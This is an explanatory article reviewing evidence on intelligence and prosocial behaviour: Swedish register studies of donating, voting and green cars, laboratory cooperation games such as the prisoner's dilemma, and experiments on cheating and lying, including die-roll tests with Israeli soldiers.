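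Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* reports that an increase of one standard deviation in ability was associated with a 40% higher chance of donating, a 31% higher chance of voting and a 14% higher chance of owning an eco-friendly car. The working paper gives 41%, 30% and 14%. All three behaviours became more common with each step up the nine-point ability scale. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to donate as men with the lowest, more than three times as likely to vote and almost twice as likely to own an eco-friendly car. The logical and verbal parts of the test predicted all three behaviours better than the spatial and technical parts did.

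### Converting a 41% rise into a correlation

Elinder and Erixson call these associations strong. The correlation of about −0.20 between IQ and crime is close in strength to a 41% rise when both are converted to the same scale, though it sounds much weaker.

In the working paper, men who scored one SD higher in ability were 7.1 percentage points more likely to donate. If that is a 41% increase, about 17% of the men donated (7.1 / 0.41). Dividing the 7.1-point difference by the SD of the outcome gives the correlation. The SD of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who did it. Here that is √(0.173 × 0.827) = 0.378, so r = 0.071 / 0.378, or about 0.19. Dividing the difference by p(1 − p) instead gives the gap in average ability between donors and non-donors, which is 0.50 SD, or about 7 IQ points.

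| Behaviour | Share of men | Rise per SD of ability | Relative rise | r | IQ gap between those who did it and those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donating to charity | 17% | 7.1 percentage points | 41% | 0.19 | 7 points |
| Voting | 43% | 12.8 percentage points | 30% | 0.26 | 8 points |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 12% | 1.7 percentage points | 14% | 0.05 | 2 points |

The rises, in percentage points and in per cent, come from the working paper. The other columns were calculated from those figures and do not appear in the paper.

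Ability therefore accounts for about 3.5% of the variance in donating, 7% in voting and 0.3% in car ownership. Donating shows a larger relative rise than voting but a weaker correlation with ability, because a relative rise depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. Among about 3,200 women who had volunteered for military service, the donation rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for each SD of ability, almost the same as for men. But about 31% of these women donated, so the relative rise was only 22%.

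As with violent convictions, the small share of men who donated limits how large r can be, here to about 0.68. The observed 0.19 is a little over a quarter of that maximum. Still, Elinder and Erixson's linear fit implies that only about 31% of men with an IQ of 130 made a recorded gift.

### Comparing twins

More intelligent people tend to have more intelligent parents, who may also have taught them to give and to vote. Elinder and Erixson compared male twins (5,890 pairs in the working paper) to remove the influence of a shared upbringing. They also adjusted for an army psychologist's rating of each man's emotional stability, sociability, persistence and initiative.

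The links with giving and voting weakened but did not disappear when Elinder and Erixson compared each man with his twin. One SD of ability went with a rise in donating of 7.6 percentage points when they treated the twins as unrelated men, and 4.7 points when they compared them within pairs. For voting, the rise fell from 12.9 points to 4.8. In the table's terms, the within-pair estimates are equivalent to correlations of about 0.12 for donating and 0.10 for voting.

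The link with cars stayed about the same size, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on. The link was barely statistically significant in the working paper (p = 0.036). Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that it was not significant in the published version, which used 5,786 pairs.

Petrova also reports that background explains about half of the original association on average, but the share differs widely between outcomes. In the working paper, about 62% of the link with giving remained after accounting for background, compared with only 37% of the link with voting. Parents may pass on the habit of voting more than the habit of giving to charity.

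Noise in the test should exaggerate the fall in both cases, as it did when the crime study compared brothers. Elinder and Erixson report that their results barely changed when they corrected for noise. This is surprising, because if the test has a reliability of 0.9 and twins' scores are only as similar as those of ordinary brothers, a full correction would raise the twin estimates by about a quarter. That would leave about 70% of the link with giving and 42% of the link with voting. Twins' scores are probably more similar than that, which would make the correction larger.

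Twins can also differ in ways that affect both their scores and their conduct. Elinder and Erixson identified twins as men with the same parents who were born in the same quarter of the same year, so their sample mixes identical twins with fraternal ones, who are no more alike genetically than other brothers. The psychologist's rating did not predict any of the three behaviours after controlling for ability and family, so differences in persistence or emotional stability probably do not explain the results. But the army designed that rating to find good soldiers, and the registers contain no measure of empathy.

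### Income and education

The data don't support higher earnings as an explanation for the link between intelligence and giving. In the working paper, adjusting the twin comparison for income, years of education, marriage and children changed the estimates only slightly. Erixson told Uppsala University that he was surprised earnings did not explain the result.

Education seems to matter more. Erixson said it plays an important role, and Petrova writes that it partly explains why the more intelligent men acted more generously. But Elinder and Erixson conclude in the published article that most of the relationship remains after adjusting for such factors.

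It is less clear that schooling itself makes people generous. In the 1950s and 1960s, Sweden lengthened compulsory schooling and put more emphasis on raising engaged and generous citizens. Municipalities introduced the reform at different times, so researchers could compare pupils under the old and new systems. Elinder (2019), in *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, reports that pupils from the new schools were no more likely than those from the old ones to give to charity, donate blood, vote or be tolerant as adults. University may have effects that longer primary schooling does not. People who stay in education may also already differ from those who leave, in which case education would predict giving without causing it.

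### Altruism surveys, ageing donors and vegetarians

Elinder and Erixson also had survey answers from 581 conscripts, who rated their own altruism from 0 to 10. Ratings were 0.15 SD higher for each additional SD of ability. The link was much weaker in the best-known international comparison, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), by Armin Falk and colleagues. They surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that altruism was 0.04 SD higher for each additional SD of cognitive skill.

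At least part of the difference probably arises because Falk and colleagues asked people to rate their own mathematical ability instead of testing it. When Elinder and Erixson put the same question to their conscripts, the answers correlated at only 0.40 with the army test. If the self-rating predicted altruism only because it partly reflects ability, a self-rating one SD higher should go with about 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06 SD more altruism. The actual figure was 0.11 SD. People who think well of their mathematics may also think well of their generosity, though in a sample of 581 the gap between 0.06 and 0.11 could easily be chance. The international result is therefore weak evidence about intelligence, even though it covers far more of the world than the Swedish one.

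Another way to deal with confounders is to compare people with their earlier selves, which removes the influence of everything about them that stays the same, including their genes and childhood. Russell James did this in *Charitable Giving and Cognitive Ability* (2011), using a long-running survey of older Americans, and found that people gave less to charity as their cognitive abilities declined. But many other things change along with those abilities, and people may give less without caring any less about the cause. An old man whose memory is failing may have medical bills, his daughter may have taken over his bank account, or he may forget to write the cheque.

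Some people also become vegetarian for the sake of animals. *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Catharine Gale and colleagues, 2007) studied 8,170 British people born in 1970 who had taken an intelligence test at age ten. At thirty, 4.5% of them said they were vegetarian. The odds of this were 38% higher for each additional SD of childhood IQ, or 20% higher after adjustment for sex, social class and qualifications. Converted as before, the 38% is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.07.

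About a third of these vegetarians said they ate fish or chicken, but excluding them made little difference to the result. The link's relevance to morality is less clear, because people also give up meat for their health and disagree about whether eating it is wrong. Only readers who think it is wrong will count this as evidence that intelligent people behave slightly better.

### Status, incentives, trust and effort

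Similar doubts apply to the Swedish measures, because people may give, vote or buy a green car for reasons other than concern for others. Cars are the clearest example, because the congestion tax Stockholm introduced in 2006 at first exempted ethanol cars. Lindgren reports in *Who is driving eco cars?* that the exemption raised the probability of choosing an ethanol car by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 3.3%. People with degrees in environmental subjects were more likely to choose fossil-fuel cars, though Lindgren considered the sample too small for firm conclusions.

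People also copy their neighbours. Tebbe, in *Peer effects in electric car adoption*, estimates that each new electric car in Sweden leads to 0.22 more electric cars in the neighbourhood within the next quarter. Tebbe links this to the spread of information, though status may also be part of the reason.

Environmental behaviour can still be evidence of motives. Campos-Mercade, Ek and colleagues (2025), in *Social Preferences and Environmental Externalities*, gave 3,718 people a choice between gaining money and sparing others a cost. Administrative records showed that those who gave up more money to avoid harming others also produced less unsorted household waste. Sorting rubbish brings little admiration and no tax exemption, so it is probably a better sign of concern for others than owning a particular car.

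Ability predicted donations much better than it predicted the choice of car, which counts against status as the main reason why intelligent men behave more prosocially. If status were the main reason, ability should predict the car best, because neighbours can see it, whereas only the charity and the tax agency see a donation unless the donor talks about it. The comparison is rough, since a car costs far more than 200 kronor and the whole household may have chosen it.

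Trust is a more plausible alternative. People who suspect that charities waste money have a reason not to give, however much they care about those in need, and people who think politicians ignore voters may not vote. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence makes people more trusting, but early hardship cuts this benefit*, reports that intelligent people tend to trust others more, but that this is much less true of those who grew up with economic or family hardship. Elinder and Erixson did not adjust for trust, so some of the remaining association may come from confidence in institutions.

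Intelligence may also help people carry out good intentions. Elinder describes a related study of vaccination against COVID-19, which protects other people as well as the person vaccinated. Swedes with higher ability got vaccinated sooner and in greater numbers, and the pattern held when twin brothers were compared. But the difference almost completely disappeared when people received a pre-booked appointment instead of booking their own. Those with lower ability were apparently willing to be vaccinated but less likely to arrange it.

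If the same is true of charity and voting, much of the association with ability reflects how organised people are rather than how much they care about others. Erixson draws a different lesson. He told Uppsala University that incentives and lower barriers are needed to reach people "who are not swayed by moral arguments". Neither the register data nor the vaccination study measured how people respond to moral arguments. The vaccination result supports his point about barriers but gives no reason to think people with lower ability care less.

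### Help that leaves no record

The tax register also misses many gifts. It covers 47% of the money that the approved charities received, and the rest came from bequests, organisations and small or anonymous gifts. Someone who gave 200 kronor once in four years counts as a donor, but someone who puts 20 kronor in a collecting tin every week does not. The data also exclude informal help, such as driving a neighbour to hospital or sending money to a brother.

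The registers' omission of other kinds of help would not matter much if the people who give to charity also did most of the other helping. *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (Tyshko, 2020) describes a study of 518 undergraduates in which the more intelligent students also behaved more prosocially in everyday life. But few undergraduates have low test scores, and most have no elderly parents to look after. Elinder and Erixson accept that less intelligent people may be equally or more prosocial in ways they did not measure, such as volunteering. The missing help could easily outweigh what the registers contain, since a man who spends ten hours a week caring for his mother gives up far more than one who makes a single gift of 200 kronor.

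## Laboratory games of sharing and cooperation

Economists avoid some of the problems with the Swedish registers by giving people real money in a laboratory and letting them decide how much to share. Everyone faces the same choice, there is nothing to organise, and the players usually stay anonymous. But the sums are small, and the other person is often a fellow student who may not need the money.

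### How the games work

In the dictator game, the experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum such as $10, and the dictator decides how much to pass to an anonymous recipient. The recipient has no say, so a purely selfish dictator keeps everything. Keeping the money involves no deception, unlike lying about a die roll, so the game measures generosity separately from honesty. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that people who give more as dictators also tend to give more to charity and help more in other tasks.

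In the public goods game, several players each decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and the experimenter doubles the pot. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 40. But players get back only half of each token they contribute, so a player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends up with 50, and the others get 30.

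The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure with two players. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one player's payoffs in a typical version.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

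Researchers can have people play once with a stranger (a one-shot game) or many times with the same partner (a repeated game). A player who cooperates in a one-shot game gives up money for someone else's benefit, which is altruistic cooperation if the player understands the rules. In a repeated game, a player may also cooperate to have the favour returned or to avoid retaliation. This is strategic cooperation, which even an entirely selfish person could choose.

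### One-shot games and intelligence

Studies have found mixed results on whether intelligent people are more generous in such games. Elinder and Erixson list a negative association in Ben-Ner, Kong and Putterman (2004), Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015) and Cueva and colleagues (2016), no association in Brandstätter and Güth (2002) and Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2013), and a positive association in Millet and Dewitte (2007) and Chen and colleagues.

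Some of these results are less clear than the list suggests. Ben-Ner and colleagues found that dictators with higher scores on the Wonderlic, a short intelligence test, gave less, and that the link was stronger among women. Brandstätter and Güth also compared dictators' gifts with cognitive test scores. Elinder and Erixson count the result as null, but *Too smart to be selfish?* (Chen, Chiu and colleagues, 2011) describes it as significantly negative. Millet and Dewitte's positive result comes from a repeated public goods game, so it is weak evidence about generosity when givers can expect nothing in return.

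Chen and colleagues' own study, which Elinder and Erixson count as positive, had mixed results. They let 185 American economics students divide money as dictators, and compared the amounts with university grades and, for 86 of the students, scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. Students with higher maths scores kept less and students with higher grades kept more, while verbal scores made no clear difference. In the fullest analysis, a student one SD higher in maths kept about 79 cents less of the $10, and a student one SD higher in grades kept about 72 cents more. (These amounts come from multiplying the published coefficients by the SDs.)

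Grades significantly predicted how much a student kept only among the 86 students with SAT scores, in an analysis that controlled for those scores. Among all 185 students, grades alone were not a significant predictor. Grades also reflect diligence, and may mostly measure it when test scores are held constant.

Small changes in procedure affected generosity more than ability did. Some students answered nine questions about dividing much smaller amounts before playing the dictator game. In a version where the recipient got three dollars for each dollar given up, these students kept about $2.60 less than those who played the game first. In the ordinary version, answering the questions first had no such effect. Students with higher grades were more generous on the nine questions, where the most generous answers cost only 12 cents in total, but less generous when $10 was at stake.

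Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues gave 162 students in Spain a test of abstract reasoning and €10 each to divide. The students gave away €2 on average, and those who scored higher on the test gave slightly less (a correlation of −0.17). A study with only 86 participants would detect a correlation of that size about one time in three, so conflicting results are unsurprising even if the true correlation is the same everywhere.

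Even personality traits that seem much closer to generosity predict behaviour in these games only weakly. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled 770 studies of personality and prosocial behaviour in six games, including the dictator game, the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. Average correlations for the traits ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. A correlation of −0.17 for reasoning ability would therefore be small, but close to the most negative average for any of those traits.

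*Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* (Kanazawa and Fontaine, 2013) also found that more intelligent people behaved more selfishly. Kanazawa and Fontaine had predicted this, arguing that human brains evolved when truly anonymous, one-off encounters were rare. On this view, many people cooperate as if someone might find out what they chose, and intelligent people are better at grasping that nobody will. If so, some less intelligent players cooperate because they misunderstand the game, and their cooperation is weak evidence of altruism.

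### The people who always keep everything

In *In Search of Homo economicus*, Yamagishi and colleagues (2014) had 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs play several rounds of economic games. Thirty-one of them (about 7%) behaved like the perfectly self-interested person of economic theory and left their partners nothing whenever they could. They had high IQs and a deliberative decision-making style. The researchers, quoted by PsyPost, found that these players were less impulsive than even the people who cooperated consistently.

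Consistent selfishness in this sample was therefore not a failure of thought or self-control, but it was rare among intelligent people. Even if all 31 consistently selfish players had been in the more intelligent half of the sample, 192 of the 223 people in that half (86%) would not have been consistently selfish.

These results seem to conflict with the Swedish registers, in which more intelligent men were more likely to give to charity. Elinder and Erixson mention a possible explanation, proposed by Millet and Dewitte, that giving away resources works as a costly signal, an act that advertises a person's abilities because others could not easily afford it. The dictator in an anonymous game has no audience to impress, but few people see a donation in a tax register either.

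A simpler explanation is that people have more reason to give in one situation than in the other. A Swedish donor gives to people in need or to medical research, whereas a player in a dictator game gives to another participant who came for the same reason and is probably no poorer. It is hard to see why morality would require the second gift. Someone who keeps €10 from another student and gives €10 to a charity that evening has arguably behaved better than someone who splits the €10 and gives nothing to charity. The small negative correlations in dictator games are therefore poor evidence that intelligent people care less about others, although they do count against the idea that intelligent people are generally more inclined to share.

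### Why selfish players cooperate in repeated games

Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma in the table repeatedly, with a fixed chance, δ, of another round after each one. Both start by cooperating, but each will defect for ever once the other defects. Economists call this strategy the grim trigger.

A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round. The second round happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected total is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3 / (1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, because the partner always defects from then on. The expected total is 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

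Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. The numerator of that last fraction is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the gap between the best payoff and the payoff when both defect.

If the chance of another round is 0.75, a pair will play four rounds on average. Each player then earns 12 if both keep cooperating, while a player who defects from the start earns 8, with 5 in the first round and a total of 3 in the rest. If there is only one round, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, and defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does.

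A selfish player who understands this calculation will cooperate when the chance of another round is 0.75 and defect in a single-round game, so ability can raise cooperation without any moral motive. Cooperation also depends on patience. If the player values the next round's money at only 60% of today's, the effective δ falls to 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and defecting becomes the better choice.

The calculation shows only that cooperation can last, because always defecting is also the best response to a partner who always defects. To reach the better outcome, players have to expect their partners to cooperate, and they have to resist the payoff of 5 in every round.

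### Cooperation at colleges with higher test scores

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) covers repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their college's average SAT score.

This evidence compares colleges, which differ in more than intelligence. Students at selective colleges tend to come from richer families, and they may expect more cooperation from each other or see more of each other after the experiment. Jones reports that the result held in a variety of checks, but a comparison of college averages cannot show which students cooperated.

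Segal and Hershberger (1999) had twins play 100 rounds against each other, and found a correlation of 0.31 between a pair's average IQ and how often both twins cooperated. But twins have reasons to be kind to each other that strangers don't. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues describe a study by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues in which a player's own ability did not predict how often they cooperated over ten rounds, although pairs with higher average ability cooperated together more often.

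### Groups sorted by IQ

The most informative experiment controlled who played with whom. It is reported in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2019. The researchers recruited University of Warwick students with no training in game theory, and 792 people took part across all versions of the experiment. On the first day, participants took tests, including Raven's matrices. Two days later they returned to play for money. In the main version, the researchers had sorted them into high-IQ and low-IQ sessions without telling them. Of roughly 100 people asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that they had been sorted by intelligence.

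The players spent 45 minutes on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each game. If both players cooperated, each earned 48 units, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round, the game had a 0.75 chance of continuing with the same partner.

The high-IQ and low-IQ groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but by the end of the session the high-IQ groups cooperated 80% to 90% of the time and the low-IQ groups about 40%. If this gap came from a general inclination to be nice, it would probably have appeared in the first round. In sessions sorted by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, the more agreeable groups did cooperate more often at the start, by about ten percentage points, but the gap largely closed with experience.

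When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 0.5, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one high-IQ session where it rose. The more intelligent players evidently had no habit of cooperating regardless of circumstances.

With these payoffs, the threshold under permanent retaliation is (50 − 48) / (50 − 25) = 0.08. Cooperation could in principle last at either 0.5 or 0.75, so the formula alone does not explain this result. The difference arises from how much a player risks by cooperating in the first round, before knowing the partner's strategy. Suppose some partners cooperate until someone defects, and the rest always defect. The table compares a player who uses the first strategy with one who always defects.

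| Chance of another round | Expected rounds | Extra earnings if the partner is willing to cooperate | Loss if the partner always defects | Share of willing partners needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 21 | 13 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 67 | 13 | 16% |

These figures follow from the payoffs in the experiment. At 0.5, two cooperators expect 2 × 48 = 96 units each, while a player who defects against a willing partner expects 50 + 25 = 75, or 21 fewer. The longer relationship triples the reward for finding a willing partner but leaves the loss from meeting a defector unchanged. Players at 0.5 therefore need to be much more confident in each other for cooperation to make sense.

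When each round had a 0.75 chance of being followed by another, defecting was a mistake in both the low-IQ and high-IQ groups. Proto and colleagues estimated the strategies people used in their last five games. In the low-IQ groups, 44% of play fitted a strategy of always defecting, though conditional cooperation (cooperating as long as the partner does) would have earned 28% more. Selfishness does not explain these players' behaviour well, because they earned less by defecting.

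### What the less intelligent players did differently

Much of the gap arose because people in the low-IQ groups were more likely to defect after a round in which both partners had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 units at once but put later rounds at risk. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In an earlier experiment, people read out letters from one side of a display and had to switch sides when a minus sign appeared. Those with lower scores more often ignored the sign.

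If goal neglect explains the difference between the groups, that difference should disappear when there is no immediate temptation to resist. Proto and colleagues tested this with the stag hunt, a game in which two cooperators earn 48 each and anyone who defects earns 25, so defecting against a cooperator brings no short-term gain. Both groups soon reached high cooperation and kept it up, with the less intelligent players cooperating as reliably as the others.

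The more intelligent players were no more forgiving than the less intelligent ones. If anything, they were quicker to defect against a partner who had just defected, which taught that partner that defecting was unprofitable. When asked afterwards why they had cooperated, the two groups were about equally likely to agree that it was right or that it made them feel nice. Self-reports are weak evidence, but these give no sign of a moral difference between the groups.

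The gap between 40% and 80–90% overstates the effect of one person's intelligence, because players in a sorted group react to each other and small differences build up. In sessions that mixed ability levels, cooperation rose over time among both the more and the less intelligent players, though it stayed higher among the more intelligent. Their earnings converged, so the more intelligent players were not profiting at the others' expense. Proto and colleagues estimated that a person of any given IQ earned about 3 units less per round in a low-IQ session. How much a player cooperated therefore depended partly on the other players.

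### The same students in both kinds of game

Differences between one-shot and repeated games could still come from differences between their participants. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues addressed this by having the same 162 students play ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners and then three ten-round games, each with a single partner. They grouped the students by reasoning ability and by how much they had given in a dictator game, so that they played with similar partners.

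Reasoning ability had opposite effects in the one-shot games and the first repeated game. The high-reasoning groups answered about ten more questions correctly than the low-reasoning groups, and a difference of that size went with about 60% lower odds of cooperating in the one-shot games and about 80% higher odds in the first repeated game. (Both figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published coefficients, −0.09 and 0.06 per correct answer.) In the second and third repeated games, ability no longer made a significant difference, presumably because the other players had learned from experience to cooperate.

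By contrast, students who had given more in the dictator game cooperated more in the one-shot games but not in the repeated ones, where self-interest already favoured cooperation for most of the game. Even these more altruistic students rarely cooperated with a partner they expected to defect. In the repeated games, between 40% and 60% of students cooperated until the last round, when cooperation collapsed because it could no longer bring gains in later rounds.

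One weakness is that everyone played the one-shot games first, so some of the change could come from practice. But practice alone would not easily explain why students with higher scores cooperated less than the others at first and more later.

Intelligence can also reduce cooperation, even in repeated games. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when told how intelligent their partners were. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less able. This makes sense if they cooperate because they expect something in return, since a partner who may make mistakes is less likely to return the cooperation.

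In the public goods game, too, more intelligent people may be better at earning money. *Different Gain/Loss Sensitivity and Social Adaptation Ability in Gifted Adolescents* reports that, in one version of the game, adolescents with higher IQs were more likely to change course after an attempt at free-riding failed. IQ correlated at 0.43 with their earnings in that situation. The researchers looked at many correlations, so this one may be partly due to chance, but they too interpreted it as a sign of strategic ability.

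### Returning a favour when nothing more can come of it

Strategy does not explain everything that intelligent players do. Burks and colleagues (2009) had about 1,000 trainee truck drivers play a one-shot game in which one person moved first and the other responded. According to Proto and colleagues, trainees with higher IQs sent more money when they moved first, which could have been a bet on getting something back. But when they moved second, they also returned more to partners who had been generous and less to those who had not, even though the game ended there and any money they returned was a loss.

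A selfish second player would keep everything, however generous the first had been. The more intelligent trainees appear to have cared about repaying kindness, or at least to have followed a norm of doing so when it cost them money. This fits poorly with the idea that intelligent people are simply better at pursuing their own interests. In the dictator game, by contrast, the recipient has done nothing to earn a share. More intelligent people may be more inclined to treat others as others have treated them, without being more generous towards strangers in general.

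VoxEU's *Why societies cooperate*, a plain-language account of the Warwick experiments, argues that repeated games resemble the interactions people have most often in real life. Colleagues, neighbours and customers usually meet again, which gives intelligent people a selfish reason to treat them well. That reason is absent when the other person can't retaliate or return a favour, as with a tourist whom a taxi driver will never see again, or someone too ill to complain about a carer. Both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have the same power to punish, so the high cooperation rates at Warwick don't show how intelligent people treat those who have no such power.

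## Tests of cheating and lying

Criminal records leave out most of the wrongdoing that people expect to get away with. To study such behaviour, researchers give people a chance to gain by cheating or lying, with no obvious risk of being caught, and count how many take it. Hugh Hartshorne, an American professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, did this with thousands of schoolchildren in the 1920s and published the results as *Studies in the Nature of Character* (1928–30).

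### Giving schoolchildren a chance to cheat

According to Fairchild's (2006) history of the project, 10,865 pupils spent an average of four hours each on the tests of deceit. In one test, pupils answered 120 vocabulary questions. The researchers secretly copied the papers, handed the originals back at a later lesson with an answer key, and asked the pupils to mark their own work. They then compared each paper with its copy to see which answers the pupil had changed. In another test, pupils had to solve a puzzle with their eyes closed. The chance of solving it three times in a row without looking was 1 in 4,096, so a pupil who succeeded three times had almost certainly peeped.

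Hartshorne and May also tested stealing. Each pupil received a box of puzzles with a dime inside and later put the box into a large container at the front of the room. The researchers had numbered the boxes to match the seating plan, so they knew who had kept the dime. To measure lying, they asked pupils whether they had cheated.

Hartshorne and May found that cheating was less common among grade-school children with higher IQs. Leveque (1966) gives their figures for 3,000 children in *The Interrelationship of Cheating, IQ, Grades, Family Socioeconomic Level, and Teacher Rating*.

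| IQ | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | 82% |
| 60–79 | 70% |
| 80–89 | 49% |
| 90–109 | 46% |
| 110–119 | 30% |
| 120–139 | 31% |
| 140 and above | 21% |

If these children's IQs followed the usual bell curve, the percentages correspond to a correlation of about −0.19 between IQ and cheating. That is almost the same as the correlation between IQ and violent convictions in Sweden. Family background may explain part of the link between IQ and cheating, but accounts of the project differ on how much it mattered. Fairchild lists a "very significant relation" between social background and honesty among the main results, whereas Leveque reports that a child from a better-off home was only slightly more likely to be honest.

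Ruffle and Tobol (2016), in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, quote a much stronger correlation from Hartshorne and May themselves, between −0.50 and −0.60. This was Hartshorne and May's best estimate for "a theoretical combination of all of our deception tests", whereas the −0.19 comes from classifying each child as a cheat or not. Both figures could be right, because children who cheated on one occasion often didn't cheat on another.

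### Why a single act of cheating is hard to predict

Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was not a general trait, although most American educators of the 1920s thought it was one that children learned in the classroom and then took home. Under their "doctrine of specificity", a child's conduct depends mainly on the situation and on what the child has learned in similar ones. An early report in Time magazine described May's tests of 245 Manhattan pupils. When teachers watched closely, 3% cheated, and more did so when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. Leveque adds that teachers could not very reliably predict which of their own pupils would cheat.

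Leveque also describes a 1946 study in which children took two tests a week apart. Two thirds of those who cheated did so on only one of the two days. If about the same number cheated each day, a child who cheated on one day had a 50% chance of cheating on the other. If 30% to 40% of the children cheated each day, the rate Hartshorne and May found among children who had the chance, the correlation between the two days would be roughly 0.2 to 0.3. This is low, but it suggests some general tendency to cheat, so Hartshorne and May probably went too far in denying one.

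A correlation this low means that a single test is an unreliable measure of a child's general tendency to cheat, which limits how well IQ can predict any one act. If two tests correlate at 0.2, each has a reliability of only 0.2. A correlation of −0.50 between IQ and the general tendency would then appear on a single test as −0.50 × √0.2, or about −0.22, and even a perfect correlation would appear as 0.45.

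Intelligence may therefore correlate only weakly with a single act but more strongly with a person's conduct over many years. But the estimate of −0.50 to −0.60 depends on which tests are combined, and Hartshorne and May's mostly involved schoolwork. Of the 29 opportunities to cheat that Fairchild lists, 22 arose in the classroom, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework.

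### Whether weaker students have more to gain

At school, less able pupils have more to gain from cheating. A pupil who knows 115 of 120 words can improve only five answers, while one who knows 60 can improve 60. A pupil who gets everything right can't cheat at all. The less able pupil may also be more afraid of failing. Two equally honest children could behave differently because only one is tempted.

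Most of the early studies that Leveque reviews agreed with Hartshorne and May about intelligence, though two studies of college students found no correlation. Paulhus and Dubois (2015) later pooled research on the question in a meta-analysis, *The Link between Cognitive Ability and Scholastic Cheating*. Pooling makes an average more precise, but it does not remove a problem that most of the studies share. If less able students usually have more to gain from cheating, the pooled correlation will reflect that difference as well as any difference in honesty.

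Some of the evidence in Leveque's review suggests that need affects cheating. In a 1941 study at a women's college, none of the A students cheated, compared with 4% of B students, 23% of C students, 75% of D students and 67% of F students. Fraternity members also cheated more than twice as often as other students, although the two groups did not differ significantly in intelligence or academic results. The researcher blamed pressure within the fraternities to get good grades. In another study, junior high school students cheated more when a test score counted for themselves than when it counted for their group.

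However, Hartshorne and May found no correlation between teachers' marks and cheating among younger children, which is hard to explain if need was the main cause. Students also differ in how they respond to the same need. PsyPost (2010) reports research led by Paulhus in which student cheats tended to be manipulative and callous, and cheated because they felt entitled to and because they disregarded morality. The best way to check whether need explains the link with ability is a test in which everyone gains the same amount from the same lie.

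### Rolling a die in private

The die-roll method, which the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013, meets this condition. People roll a die in private and receive a reward that depends only on the number they report, so a six is worth as much to a weak student as to a strong one, unless one of them needs the money more. The researchers cannot tell whether any particular person lied, but they know that a large honest group would report each number about a sixth of the time, with an average close to 3.5.

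Ruffle and Tobol used this method with 427 Israeli soldiers in their first year of compulsory service. For each point reported, a soldier could leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday, so a six was worth three hours. The median soldier valued three hours at 100 shekels, when combat soldiers earned 700 shekels a month and other soldiers 300 to 500. The soldiers reported an average of 3.87. An honest group of this size would average between 3.34 and 3.66 about 95% of the time, so some soldiers almost certainly lied.

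Soldiers with higher army entrance scores reported lower numbers. Those who scored 52 or more, the threshold for officer training, reported an average of 3.5, as expected from honest reporting, while those who scored below 52 averaged 4.21. Each extra point on the entrance score went with a report 0.13 lower, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.20. (This figure and the one for civilians below are calculated from the published coefficients and SDs.) A correlation of this size is fairly strong for a single die roll, because even completely honest people report different numbers by chance.

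But the entrance score measures more than ability. For men, a third of it comes from an interviewer who tries to judge honesty, among other things. The written exams also contain questions meant to catch inconsistent answers. So the army might simply have been good at identifying honest recruits.

Ruffle and Tobol repeated the experiment with 156 people at a Jerusalem shopping mall who had finished their military service. They paid each person 10 shekels for every point reported, and gave them a 12-item version of Raven's matrices and the three-question CRT. Their old entrance scores predicted their reports even better, with a correlation of about −0.4. The entrance scores also correlated at 0.80 with the Raven's results, but at no more than 0.09 in either direction with any self-reported measure of honesty.

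| Test result | People | Reported a six | Reported a one, two or three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's: 5 to 9 correct | 40 | 48% | 10% |
| Raven's: 10 correct | 28 | 21% | 21% |
| Raven's: 11 correct | 43 | 12% | 42% |
| Raven's: 12 correct | 45 | 11% | 38% |
| CRT: 0 correct | 41 | 41% | 15% |
| CRT: 1 correct | 49 | 18% | 22% |
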